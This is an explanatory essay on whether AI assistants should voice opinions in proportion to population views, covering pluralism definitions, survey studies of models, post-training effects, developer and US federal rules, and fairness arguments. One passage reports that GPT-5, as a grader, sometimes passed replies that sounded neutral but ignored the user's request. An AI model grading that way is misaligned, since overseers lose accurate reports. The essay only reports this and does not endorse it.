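# Whether AI assistants should answer opinion questions in proportion to population views

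## What does it mean to answer in proportion to population views?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions on which people disagree, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, whether a tax is fair, or whether to leave a job. Developers have to decide how an assistant should handle these questions, since one program answers them for millions of users. One proposal is to match the spread of opinion among people, so that a view held by 60% of people appears in 60% of the assistant's answers to that question. Research on *pluralistic alignment* develops this idea technically, trying to make AI systems reflect the variety of human values, whereas ordinary training aims at an average.

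Suppose, as a running example, that a user asks an AI assistant whether voting in national elections should be compulsory. In the user's country, 60% of adults think voting should stay voluntary (view A), 30% think everyone should have to vote, with a small fine for staying at home (view B), and 10% think only first-time voters should have to vote (view C). The adults of that country are the *reference population*, the group whose distribution of views the assistant is to match or report. Which group should be the reference population is a separate dispute, and this example uses the country's adults.

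### Four kinds of opinion question

Here, an *opinion question* is one that informed people disagree on and have no agreed method of settling. The shape of the Earth is not an opinion question, however many people get it wrong. Opinion questions fall into four kinds, and the share of a population that holds a given view means something different in each.

Some opinion questions are matters of taste, such as whether anchovy ice cream is any good. Nobody is mistaken about that, and if 60% of people like it, that figure is a fair guide to whether a stranger will. Other questions depend on contested values. Two people can agree on every fact about euthanasia and still disagree about whether the law should allow it, and here the share of people holding each view shows where a society stands. Questions about disputed facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, have a true answer,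 but informed people read the evidence differently. The shares then show what people believe, which may not follow the evidence. Personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, depend on that partner and on what the person asking wants, and no public survey covers either.

OpenAI (2025) divided questions in a similar way in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On factual questions, the assistant was to stress the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of preference, it was to chat and respect the user's taste. On moral questions, it was to give context without taking a stance, except that it should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong. That list did not include personal decisions, but other rules in the document applied to them. The assistant was to support users without making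 their decisions for them, and in a sample reply it tells a user who is wondering about breaking up that only they can decide. On legal, medical and financial matters, it was to inform users and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, so when a user asks about buying a company's shares, it offers to set out the case for and against. OpenAI has since rewritten the document. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), under the version of 29 October 2026 the assistant should still be objective unless a user or developer explicitly requests a particular perspective.

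Real questions tend to mix values and facts. Compulsory voting is partly about values (may the state force people to take part in politics?) and partly about disputed facts (do reluctant voters choose carelessly, and do they change who wins?). The 60% who hold view A therefore include people who would object to compulsion whatever its effects and people who would change their minds if the effects turned out well, but the single figure doesn't distinguish between them.

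### How a model arrives at a reply

A language model, the part of an assistant that produces text, works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the conversation so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then either picks the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Suppose that after the question about voting, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.3 and "Only" 0.1. Every user gets "No" under greedy decoding, but only about six in ten do under random drawing. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "No" usually goes on to support voluntary voting. Two users who type the same words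 can therefore get opposite answers under random drawing.

Even if a model's probabilities match the population's views, its answers may not. Most systems have a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the system draws an answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, so 60/30/10 becomes roughly 78/20/2. A developer who wanted proportional answers would have to control this setting as well as the model.

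There is also a gap between words and views. "No", "I'd keep it voluntary" and "People should be free to stay at home" are different strings that express view A, so the probability of A is the sum over all the replies that amount to it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that such sums are hard to make for realistic replies: it is not obvious where a "probably not" belongs. They also separate two aims that pull the probabilities apart. In its initial training a model learns to match the text that people have written, frequencies included. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant, often rewards individual replies that people prefer, and on that measure alone the best strategy is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. (In practice developers add a penalty for straying too far from the original model.)

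The voting case shows why the aims conflict. Always guessing A gives a randomly chosen citizen's view correctly 60% of the time, while guessing in proportion is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A system built to give the single best guess should therefore always guess A.

Matching written text also doesn't guarantee matching a population. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work which found that language models lean towards describing bananas as green because of what people bother to write down. Text can distort opinions in the same way, since the people who write about compulsory voting may not resemble the people who have a view on it.

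### Three definitions of pluralism

The vocabulary of the debate comes largely from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which lays out a research programme for pluralistic alignment. *Position* defines three ways in which a model's answers to a question can be pluralistic.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, in political science the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. With R as the set of reasonable question-and-answer pairs, the window for a question is

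W(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R },

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), that is, if it gives all the reasonable answers, whether as a set or blended into one reply. For the voting question the window is {A, B, C}, provided that 10% counts as a significant swath. The definition does not fix a threshold, though the paper suggests that a developer might set one by polling. Once a view is inside the window its share no longer matters.

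*Steerable pluralism* adds an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. A model is steerably pluralistic if its output M(x, a) faithfully reflects the attribute it is given. It should presumably defend A when asked to answer as a libertarian, and B when asked to answer as someone who considers voting a civic duty. The shares don't affect the answer here either, because the user or the developer chooses the perspective.

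*Distributional pluralism* is where proportion enters. A model has this property, with respect to a reference population G, if it is as likely to give each answer as G is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g marks the chosen group. In the voting case the model should produce A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. In the plain words of Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, if 70% of a population hold an opinion, the model generates it 70% of the time. The human side of the formula is itself an estimate, since it comes from surveys.

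Researchers measure how far a model falls short by calculating the distance between the two distributions. A simple measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. A model that always answers A is at a distance of 0.4 from the 60/30/10 population, while a model that picks each of the three views with equal probability is at about 0.27. By this measure, an assistant that always voices the majority view represents this population worse than one that ignores the shares altogether.

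Sorensen and colleagues list mostly research uses for distributional pluralism: simulating populations, piloting surveys, designing survey questions, and studying the internet as a record of culture. They did not propose it as a general rule for answering users, and they discuss advice-giving under Overton pluralism. They write that the randomness of distributional pluralism is "not desirable in all cases" and may not suit customer support. They add that a distributional model would often express a common view even if it were harmful, while limiting answers to a reasonable range might filter it out. They also point out that a general assistant has no obvious target population, and that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how common each view is.

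They also knew of no training procedure aimed at this kind of match. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) still reports few attempts. It describes one that uses a separate language model to represent each community, weighted by that community's share of the population. The method works only if each model represents its community accurately, which is difficult to test.

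### Two policies under one phrase

Distributional pluralism is a property of a model's replies over many conversations. A model can apply it when answering users through *proportional sampling*, in which each reply expresses one view, chosen with probability equal to the share of the reference population that holds it. The model's own token probabilities could produce this split, or the developer could use ordinary software to choose the view. For example, if 60% of the population holds view A, 30% holds B and 10% holds C, the software could pick a random number from 1 to 100 and instruct the model to argue for A if the number is 60 or below, B if it is from 61 to 90, and C if it is above 90.

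*Proportional reporting* also respects the 60/30/10 split, but the assistant states in its reply what share of the reference population holds each view. Wagner and Abend recommend that models state probabilities in their text more generally, and call this second-order prediction because the model predicts a whole distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well models simulate opinion surveys, uses this method by giving the model a survey question with its answer options and having it estimate the share for each. An assistant could also look up the shares in a poll instead of estimating them.

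If a thousand users ask the voting question, sampling gives about 600 of them a case for voluntary voting, 300 a case for compulsory voting and 100 a case for compelling first-time voters, whereas reporting gives all thousand the same three figures. Sampling matches population views only across all the users, and no single user sees the proportions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this objection to every definition based on a set of replies, because a person in a conversation gets one reply, shaped by what they and the assistant have already written. Under sampling, even a user who asked the question in five fresh conversations would have a 59% chance of never seeing the case for compelling first-time voters.

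The two policies also produce different claims. A sampled reply makes a claim about voting itself, while a report only describes what the public thinks about voting. The report can be wrong if the poll was old or the sample was poor.

Three other policies do not aim at proportion. *Laying out the range* presents all reasonable views in one reply, and corresponds to Overton pluralism. A *considered answer* presents a single view as the best supported, with the assistant's reasons. *Abstaining* means declining to take a side, by refusing, changing the subject or giving only background facts. Steerable pluralism has no counterpart among the five policies because it concerns what happens after someone has asked for a perspective. Here is what each policy might produce.

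| Policy | Reply to "Should voting in national elections be compulsory?" |
|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | To about 60% of users: "No. The right to vote includes the right not to." To about 30%: "Yes. Everyone lives with the result, so everyone should take part, and a small fine is enough to ensure it." To about 10%: "Only for first-time voters. Voting once builds the habit, and after that people can choose." |
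| Proportional reporting | "In this country 60% of adults want voting to stay voluntary, 30% would make it compulsory for everyone, and 10% only for first-time voters." |
| Laying out the range | "Some people say that the right to vote includes the right to stay away. Others say that everyone should share a duty whose results bind everyone. Others again would compel only first-time voters, to build the habit." |
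| Considered answer | "On balance yes, with a small fine. Politicians can neglect groups that rarely vote, and an hour every few years is a light burden. The best objection is that nobody should have to endorse a candidate, but a blank ballot meets it." |
| Abstaining | "I'd rather not take a side on that. Australia fines people who fail to vote without a good reason; most democracies leave voting voluntary." |

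The considered answer in the table is view B, which only 30% of the population holds. This answer depends on the reasons considered, and different reasons might have led to A. A new poll would change the answer only if it bore on those reasons.

The policies are not always easy to tell apart. OpenAI's 2025 document accepted two replies to a user who asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. The assistant could abstain by saying that it has no opinions but can present several perspectives, or it could lay out the range of views by summarising what proponents and critics argue and asking for the user's own view. The document also included a sample reply to a user who insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, in which the assistant flips an imaginary coin and answers "yes". This differs from proportional sampling because the odds don't depend on polls and the user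 knows that the answer came from a coin flip.

The same document used proportion in yet another sense. Where a topic has several sides, the assistant was to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. This is a weighted form of laying out the range, in which view A gets more sentences than view C. The two weights can conflict when the more popular view has weaker evidence.

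Some of the policies combine easily. Sorensen and colleagues worry that a badly drawn Overton window leads to *false balance*, the presentation of views as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. As a remedy, they suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer next to its content. If "support" means public support, a reply that does this both lays out the range of views and reports their proportions. Proportional sampling is harder to combine. A model that includes A, B and C in every reply never gives A alone, but proportional sampling would require it to do so six times in ten. Sorensen and colleagues accordingly warn that the Overton and distributional kinds of pluralism may conflict within a single model.

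## How do assistants answer opinion questions now?

A model could match a population's views without anyone planning it, because it learns from text that millions of people wrote. Researchers test this by giving models questions from opinion polls and comparing their answers with those of the people polled.

### Giving a survey to a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the usual method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They show the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and record the probability it gives to each letter as the next token. They set aside the probability of refusing, which they compare separately, then rescale the rest to add up to 1 and treat the result as the model's opinion distribution. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to voluntary voting, 0.04 to compulsory voting, 0.01 to compelling only first-time voters, and 0.5 to refusing.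 Its opinion distribution is then 90%, 8% and 2%, even though it is as likely to refuse as to answer. The human distribution comes from the survey's respondents, weighted to correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents.

A common measure of the gap is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Wu and Bodhwani give the formula for the underlying divergence:

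JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all the answers, of p × log(p/m), where p and m are the probabilities that P and M give to the answer. The distance is the square root of JS. Take the country that splits 60/30/10 on voting and a model that always picks voluntary voting, so P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (1, 0, 0). The average M is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). With logarithms to base 2:

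- KL(P‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) ≈ −0.249 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.151
- KL(Q‖M) = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322
- JS ≈ ½(0.151 + 0.322) ≈ 0.236, and the distance is √0.236 ≈ 0.49

On this scale, 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would score 0.28. With natural logarithms the 0.49 becomes 0.40, so distances from different papers may not be comparable, and Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to state the base they use. They also warn that a single distance can hide important failures. Models that split 70/30/0 and 70/20/10 are equally far from this population in total variation distance, but the first never gives the smallest group's answer.

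Both measures ignore the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always picks "not at all". Both measures still score the two models as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. On a four-point scale, that is one step for "a fair amount" and three for "not at all". Their alignment score divides this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

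### The first two surveys

Santurkar and colleagues applied this method to OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel polls. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less closely, and the groups they matched best were more liberal, educated and wealthy. OpenAI's davinci, which was not tuned this way, scored 0.77 both for liberals and for people who call themselves very conservative. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative. It also assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers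 only slightly closer to that group's.

Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark, and they write that exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable.

Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the approach beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, they built it from 353 World Values Survey questions and 2,203 Pew questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed version with 2,088 questions covering 131 countries. Durmus and colleagues found that models put most of their probability on a few answers to questions where people's answers were more spread out. They tested only post-trained models, so they could not tell where the concentration came from.

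### Before and after post-training

Sorensen and colleagues compared models from before and after post-training on GlobalOpinionQA, averaging over five ways of wording the prompt. Almost every model's answers were further from human answers after post-training. On US answers, the Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. Japanese and American answers are 0.26 apart, so even before post-training both models were further from Americans than the Japanese are. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The researchers advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm that the two versions they compared came from before and after post-training.

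*Emulate or Estimate?* repeats the comparison on newer open models, using 59 Pew questions about economic issues. Each model answered every question 100 times in free text rather than choosing from lettered options, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories.

| Study and measure | Model | Distance from US public before post-training | After |
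|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues, Jensen-Shannon | LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| | LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| | Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| | GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *Emulate or Estimate?*, total variation | Qwen3 14B | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| | Olmo 3 32B | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The newer models got worse after post-training, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety and told the post-trained versions to reflect the full range of American opinion. Even before post-training, the models scored about the same as an even spread of answers over the four options, which would have scored 0.25. They did clearly better than an even spread on the Wasserstein measure, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers.

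A model can also have a large distance while favouring the most popular answer. The model in the hand calculation always picked that answer and scored 0.49. Much of the rise in distance after post-training could come just from models concentrating on one answer, whichever answer it is.

Reward training tends to produce this kind of concentration. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for its ideal result:

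π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)).

Here π_base is the model before training, r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Suppose the model initially defends voluntary and compulsory voting equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the reply that defends voluntary voting. A standard reward model would give that reply a reward higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The trained model would then defend voluntary voting 88% of the time if β is 10, and 98% of the time if β is 20.

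Dierking and colleagues then trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of value disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to favour that side on new questions, including those on topics left out of the training. With more training, they also got worse at taking the other side when told to. The experiment shows what deliberately one-sided training can do, but commercial assistants go through a more mixed process. The paper also proposes a way to counter the problem, which could be a starting point for a developer who wanted proportional sampling. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, a second model classifies the replies, and training keeps the mix close to that target while still raising the reward. In the paper's tests, this moved the model's answers closer to the target.

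### What the newest models do

Leading AI companies don't release the versions of their models that existed before post-training, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison with those models. Researchers mostly test the finished models by having them answer as invented people, or personas, and adding up the answers.

Assistants' answers still match population views poorly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, answered eight questions as 640 Korean personas. The average gap between a model's figures and the real population's ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points. The gap was 31 points for GPT-6 Sol and 30 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini, so progress in general ability had not helped. With American personas, GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer 97 to 100% of the time on three of five Pew questions.

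*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that the most frequent option made up about 46% of answers from Gemini and GPT-5 mini, compared with 30% of people's answers. On one question, "not at all interested" made up 20% of people's answers but only 0.1% of the models', while "quite interested" made up 33% of people's answers and 89% of GPT-5 mini's. This may be because post-training favours answers that people approve of over answers that people give. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found something similar in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, which tested how well 120 pairs of models, before and after post-training, predicted what people do in games. In games of several rounds, where people bluff and retaliate, the model from before post-training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to textbook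 strategies, the post-trained model usually predicted better. Extending this explanation from games to opinions is a guess.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test with 20 OpinionQA questions and five personas for each. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. This is less damning than it looks, because a real person asked the same question 50 times would mostly repeat themselves too. Representing population views depends more on whether different personas answer differently enough, and the Korean and American results are bad on that measure.

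These studies test how well a model imitates people, which is not quite the same as answering a user who asks whether voting should be compulsory. But they suggest that telling a model to speak as a random citizen isn't enough to get proportional answers. Models can often describe the spread of public opinion better than they can reproduce it, as *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also finds, so the problem isn't simply ignorance. Switching between assistants might not restore the variety either. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, for one-word answers in 96 categories, and in 28 of them the same answer made up at least 80% of all replies. These were not opinion questions, but models from different companies had clearly converged on the same answers.

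### Several views inside one reply

Multiple-choice tests leave out replies that give both sides, which users of assistants often see. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 short controversial questions to Llama 2 7B before and after post-training, drew five replies to each, and had GPT-4 label every reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most replies were labelled "yes" or "no" before post-training and "both" afterwards. After post-training, the five replies to a question also usually took the same stance, and the average reply grew from 37 words to 412.

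So variety across replies had fallen while variety inside each reply had risen. Lake and colleagues also checked whether useful content had disappeared along the way. When a reply from the original model contained something that the post-trained reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the original reply as unhelpful. They conclude that post-training mostly gathers up the good material and drops the rest. I'd be cautious about that conclusion if

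 only because GPT-4 is itself a post-trained model, and may undervalue an unusual view that a person would want to hear. Llama 2 7B is also small and dates from 2023. And "both" isn't always a good answer: one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

Models' free-text replies are also less varied than people's outside opinion questions. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, gave five open models creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope. Depending on the task, the models' replies closely matched 35% to 47% of the human responses, while replies from a second group of people of the same size closely matched about 89%.

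Multiple-choice survey questions have no option for presenting every view. A model that would describe all three views on voting in a conversation has to pick one in the test, so its pick is weak evidence of what users would read. The free-text test in *Emulate or Estimate?* has the same limitation, because the researchers told the models to return only a participant's answer. If researchers did count replies that cover all sides, a model that always gave them would look as far from the public as possible, even though it told every user about every view. This is because hardly anyone answers a pollster by covering all sides.

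### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and the US federal rules on neutral AI all call for some form of balance, neutrality or restraint, but none requires proportional sampling or reporting.

The closest current rule to answering in proportion to population views is in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which better accepted and better supported sides of a topic get more attention. That rule covers only how much space a view gets within a reply, so it doesn't require the assistant to pick a side at random or cite poll figures.

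Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values it wants its assistant Claude to have, favours balanced information on political questions over unrequested opinions. Anthropic also says, in describing its even-handedness evaluation, that Claude should stay factually accurate and comprehensive on any topic. The evaluation gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same issue from opposite political sides, and another model grades whether it handled both equally well. Anthropic said its then-latest model scored 94% for even-handedness (Roytburg, 2025).

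The score depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts that used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. Their grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Even-handedness in this sense differs from proportion. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of voluntary voting, and another asks for one in favour of compelling only first-time voters to vote. An even-handed assistant writes both essays equally well, even though six times as many people hold the first view.

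The US rules apply to language models that the federal government buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for these models. That December, the Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritize accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

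Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and new contracts must include the principles, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages compliance (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025). *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes the memo's requirements as mainly about transparency.

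Neither principle depends on how many people hold a view. An assistant that reported poll shares would probably satisfy both, since the shares are facts about the public. Proportional sampling fits less well, because three in ten users who asked about compulsory voting would get an unrequested argument for it. A developer might defend sampling by telling users how the system picks a side, since the guidance allows judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user". Without that notice, each reply would look like the partisan advocacy that the order is meant to prevent.

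## What are the arguments for proportional answers?

None of those rules requires proportional answers, so their supporters have to argue for them. The natural first argument is fairness between people.

### Equal standing

The argument from equal standing has three premises:

1. Informed people disagree on an opinion question and have no agreed way to settle it, so nobody's view has a better claim to be voiced than anybody else's.
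2. An assistant that gives every user the same view gives extra weight to the people who hold it, and the developer decides who those people are.
3. Proportional sampling gives every person the same weight. In a country of ten million adults, each adds one ten-millionth to the chance that the assistant voices their view.

It follows that the assistant should sample in proportion.

The second premise is right that reward training can turn a slim majority among raters into a near-uniform answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that the outcome is fragile when developers leave out the usual penalty for straying from the original model. In that case, if 501 of 1,001 raters favour voluntary voting, every user gets the case for it, and if one of the 501 changes sides, every user gets the case against it. This is hard to defend as a way of treating the other 500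 raters as equals.

Sampling still leaves the developer some control, because someone has to pick the reference population (which is itself disputed), word the question and list the answers. If the list offers only "voluntary" and "compulsory", the 10% who would compel only first-time voters have to choose one or drop out of the poll, and users never hear their view. Setting up the poll gives the developer less power than choosing which answer the assistant gives, and outsiders can check the setup if the developer publishes the poll.

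The first premise is also too broad. Some people think that members of a certain religion should not be allowed to vote. An assistant that gave this view its share of replies would be respecting the people who hold it as equals by telling users that other people are not equals. A defender could exclude such views, but the developer would then be judging opinions by their content again.

The larger gap in the argument is that respecting people equally doesn't require giving their opinions equal airtime. Each adult gets one vote in an election because the result binds everyone, whereas an assistant's reply about compulsory voting binds nobody. A citizen whose view the assistant rarely presents can still speak, organise and vote. Similarly, a teacher explaining the euthanasia debate owes every pupil equal respect but needn't divide the lesson by how many pupils hold each view.

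A defender can answer that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users is more like a whole school system than one teacher, so leaving a view out implies that its holders don't count. That seems right, but it's a reason to give each view a fair hearing, which an assistant can also do by laying out the range of views. Sorensen and colleagues cite political theorists such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls in support of pluralism as a value in itself, but accepting that other people hold competing values doesn't commit anyone to representing those values in proportion to how many people hold them.

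The argument also leaves out the user. Someone who asks whether voting should be compulsory presumably wants help thinking about it, but under sampling, the answer they get depends on a random draw meant to be fair to other people. Equal standing is therefore a good reason not to make the developer's favourite view the default everywhere, but a weak reason to answer in proportion to population views.

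### Variety

Another argument is that proportional answers would help keep public opinion varied. One system answers hundreds of millions of people. If it gives them all the same view and some of them adopt it, opinion becomes more uniform. This is bad for a society, because people stop hearing good objections and everyone makes the same mistakes. Assistants should therefore vary their answers, and the existing spread of opinion is the obvious pattern to follow.

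Researchers call this sort of uniformity *algorithmic monoculture*, meaning that many people or institutions rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike. For example, a job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but if every employer uses the same screening software, they will all reject that applicant. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this kind of unfairness increases when many decision-makers share an algorithm.

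In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of monoculture in assistants' replies. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For each request, participants chose between four replies: a model's ordinary reply, one that expressed balanced values, and two that expressed values at opposite ends of a scale. The main scales came from the World Values Survey and ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

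People in every country vary widely on both scales. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o placed each reply on the scales. In English, almost all replies from all 21 models combined secular values with autonomy, a combination held by only 41% of the people surveyed. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, so individual placements are rough, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain why all 21 models leaned the same way in English.

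Raising a model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, did not reliably make the replies more diverse, because different words can express the same values. When the researchers drew four replies separately, on average 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained one that stressed security. When they asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. It is meant to let developers learn preferences that raters can't express when all the replies are alike.

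This is good evidence that models' replies are more uniform than people's preferences. But most of the requests were not opinion questions, and the study did not test whether uniform replies make people's opinions more uniform.

An assistant would give more varied answers if it picked each view equally often than if it answered in proportion. With the 60/30/10 split on voting, two random users would get different views 67% of the time under equal odds, compared with 54% under proportional sampling. Someone who cares only about variety should therefore prefer equal odds. Proportion needs some further reason, such as a wish to leave the balance of opinion where it is.

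Sorensen and colleagues say that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, but sampling spreads those ideas across users and shows each user only one. Users may still encounter the others in conversation, for example if a sister who got the case for compulsion argues with a brother who got the case against. An assistant that gives both of them all three views doesn't have to rely on that conversation. The prompt that worked for Zhang and colleagues was similar, since it made the model produce its varied answers all at once.

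### Fair lotteries

When a group has to choose one option and its members can't agree, one fair way to choose is a lottery in which everyone has the same chance of deciding. If an assistant must voice a single view, the argument goes, it should choose that view by the same kind of lottery, so each view's chance of being voiced would equal the share of the population that holds it.

Social choice theorists, who study group decisions mathematically, call such a lottery *random dictatorship*. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one, and choosing the option ranked first on it. In the voting example, this gives the same odds as proportional sampling.

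Under random dictatorship, where one ballot drawn at random decides the winner, nobody gains by lying. Suppose 45% of voters put A first, 40% put B first, and 15% put C first and B second. Under plurality voting A wins, so C's supporters do better by pretending to favour B, which then wins with 55%. Under random dictatorship the same lie moves 15 percentage points of probability from C, their favourite, to B. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and its first choice then wins, so voters do best by putting their real favourite first.

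Gibbard proved that hardly any other rule has this property. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings into probabilities for the options, and called a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever benefit from misreporting. He showed that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter's ballot has any effect and rules that can only choose between two fixed options. A corollary that he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein applies when there are at least three options and the rule never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers. A strategy-proof rule must then pick one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and choose that voter's top option. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter must have the same chance of being picked, which makes the rule random dictatorship.

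Gibbard thought his theorem showed how much a community would have to give up to prevent strategic voting, which is nearly the opposite of showing that proportional answers are best. He called his examples "unattractive" and regarded every rule of this type as "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

One defect of random dictatorship is that it uses only first choices. Suppose 60% of people favour A and 40% favour B, and each side values its own option at 1, the other side's at 0, and a compromise, D, at 0.9. The lottery is worth 0.6 on average to A's supporters and 0.4 to B's, so everyone would rather have D for certain, but D never wins because nobody ranks it first.

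Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, fix this defect with bargaining. They consider a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and imagine a parliament in that person's head where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They call this *proportional chances voting*. Because a minority's votes always carry some chance of winning, a bare majority can't simply impose its will, and even a large party has reason to offer concessions.

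Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. Few delegates like the curry best, but none of them strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on it.

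However, they worry that the lottery might pick an option that almost everyone rejects. They suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, to encourage compromise, but that the option with the most votes then wins. People who answer a poll about voting don't bargain with one another, so an assistant that samples from the poll has the randomness of a lottery without the compromise that is its main benefit.

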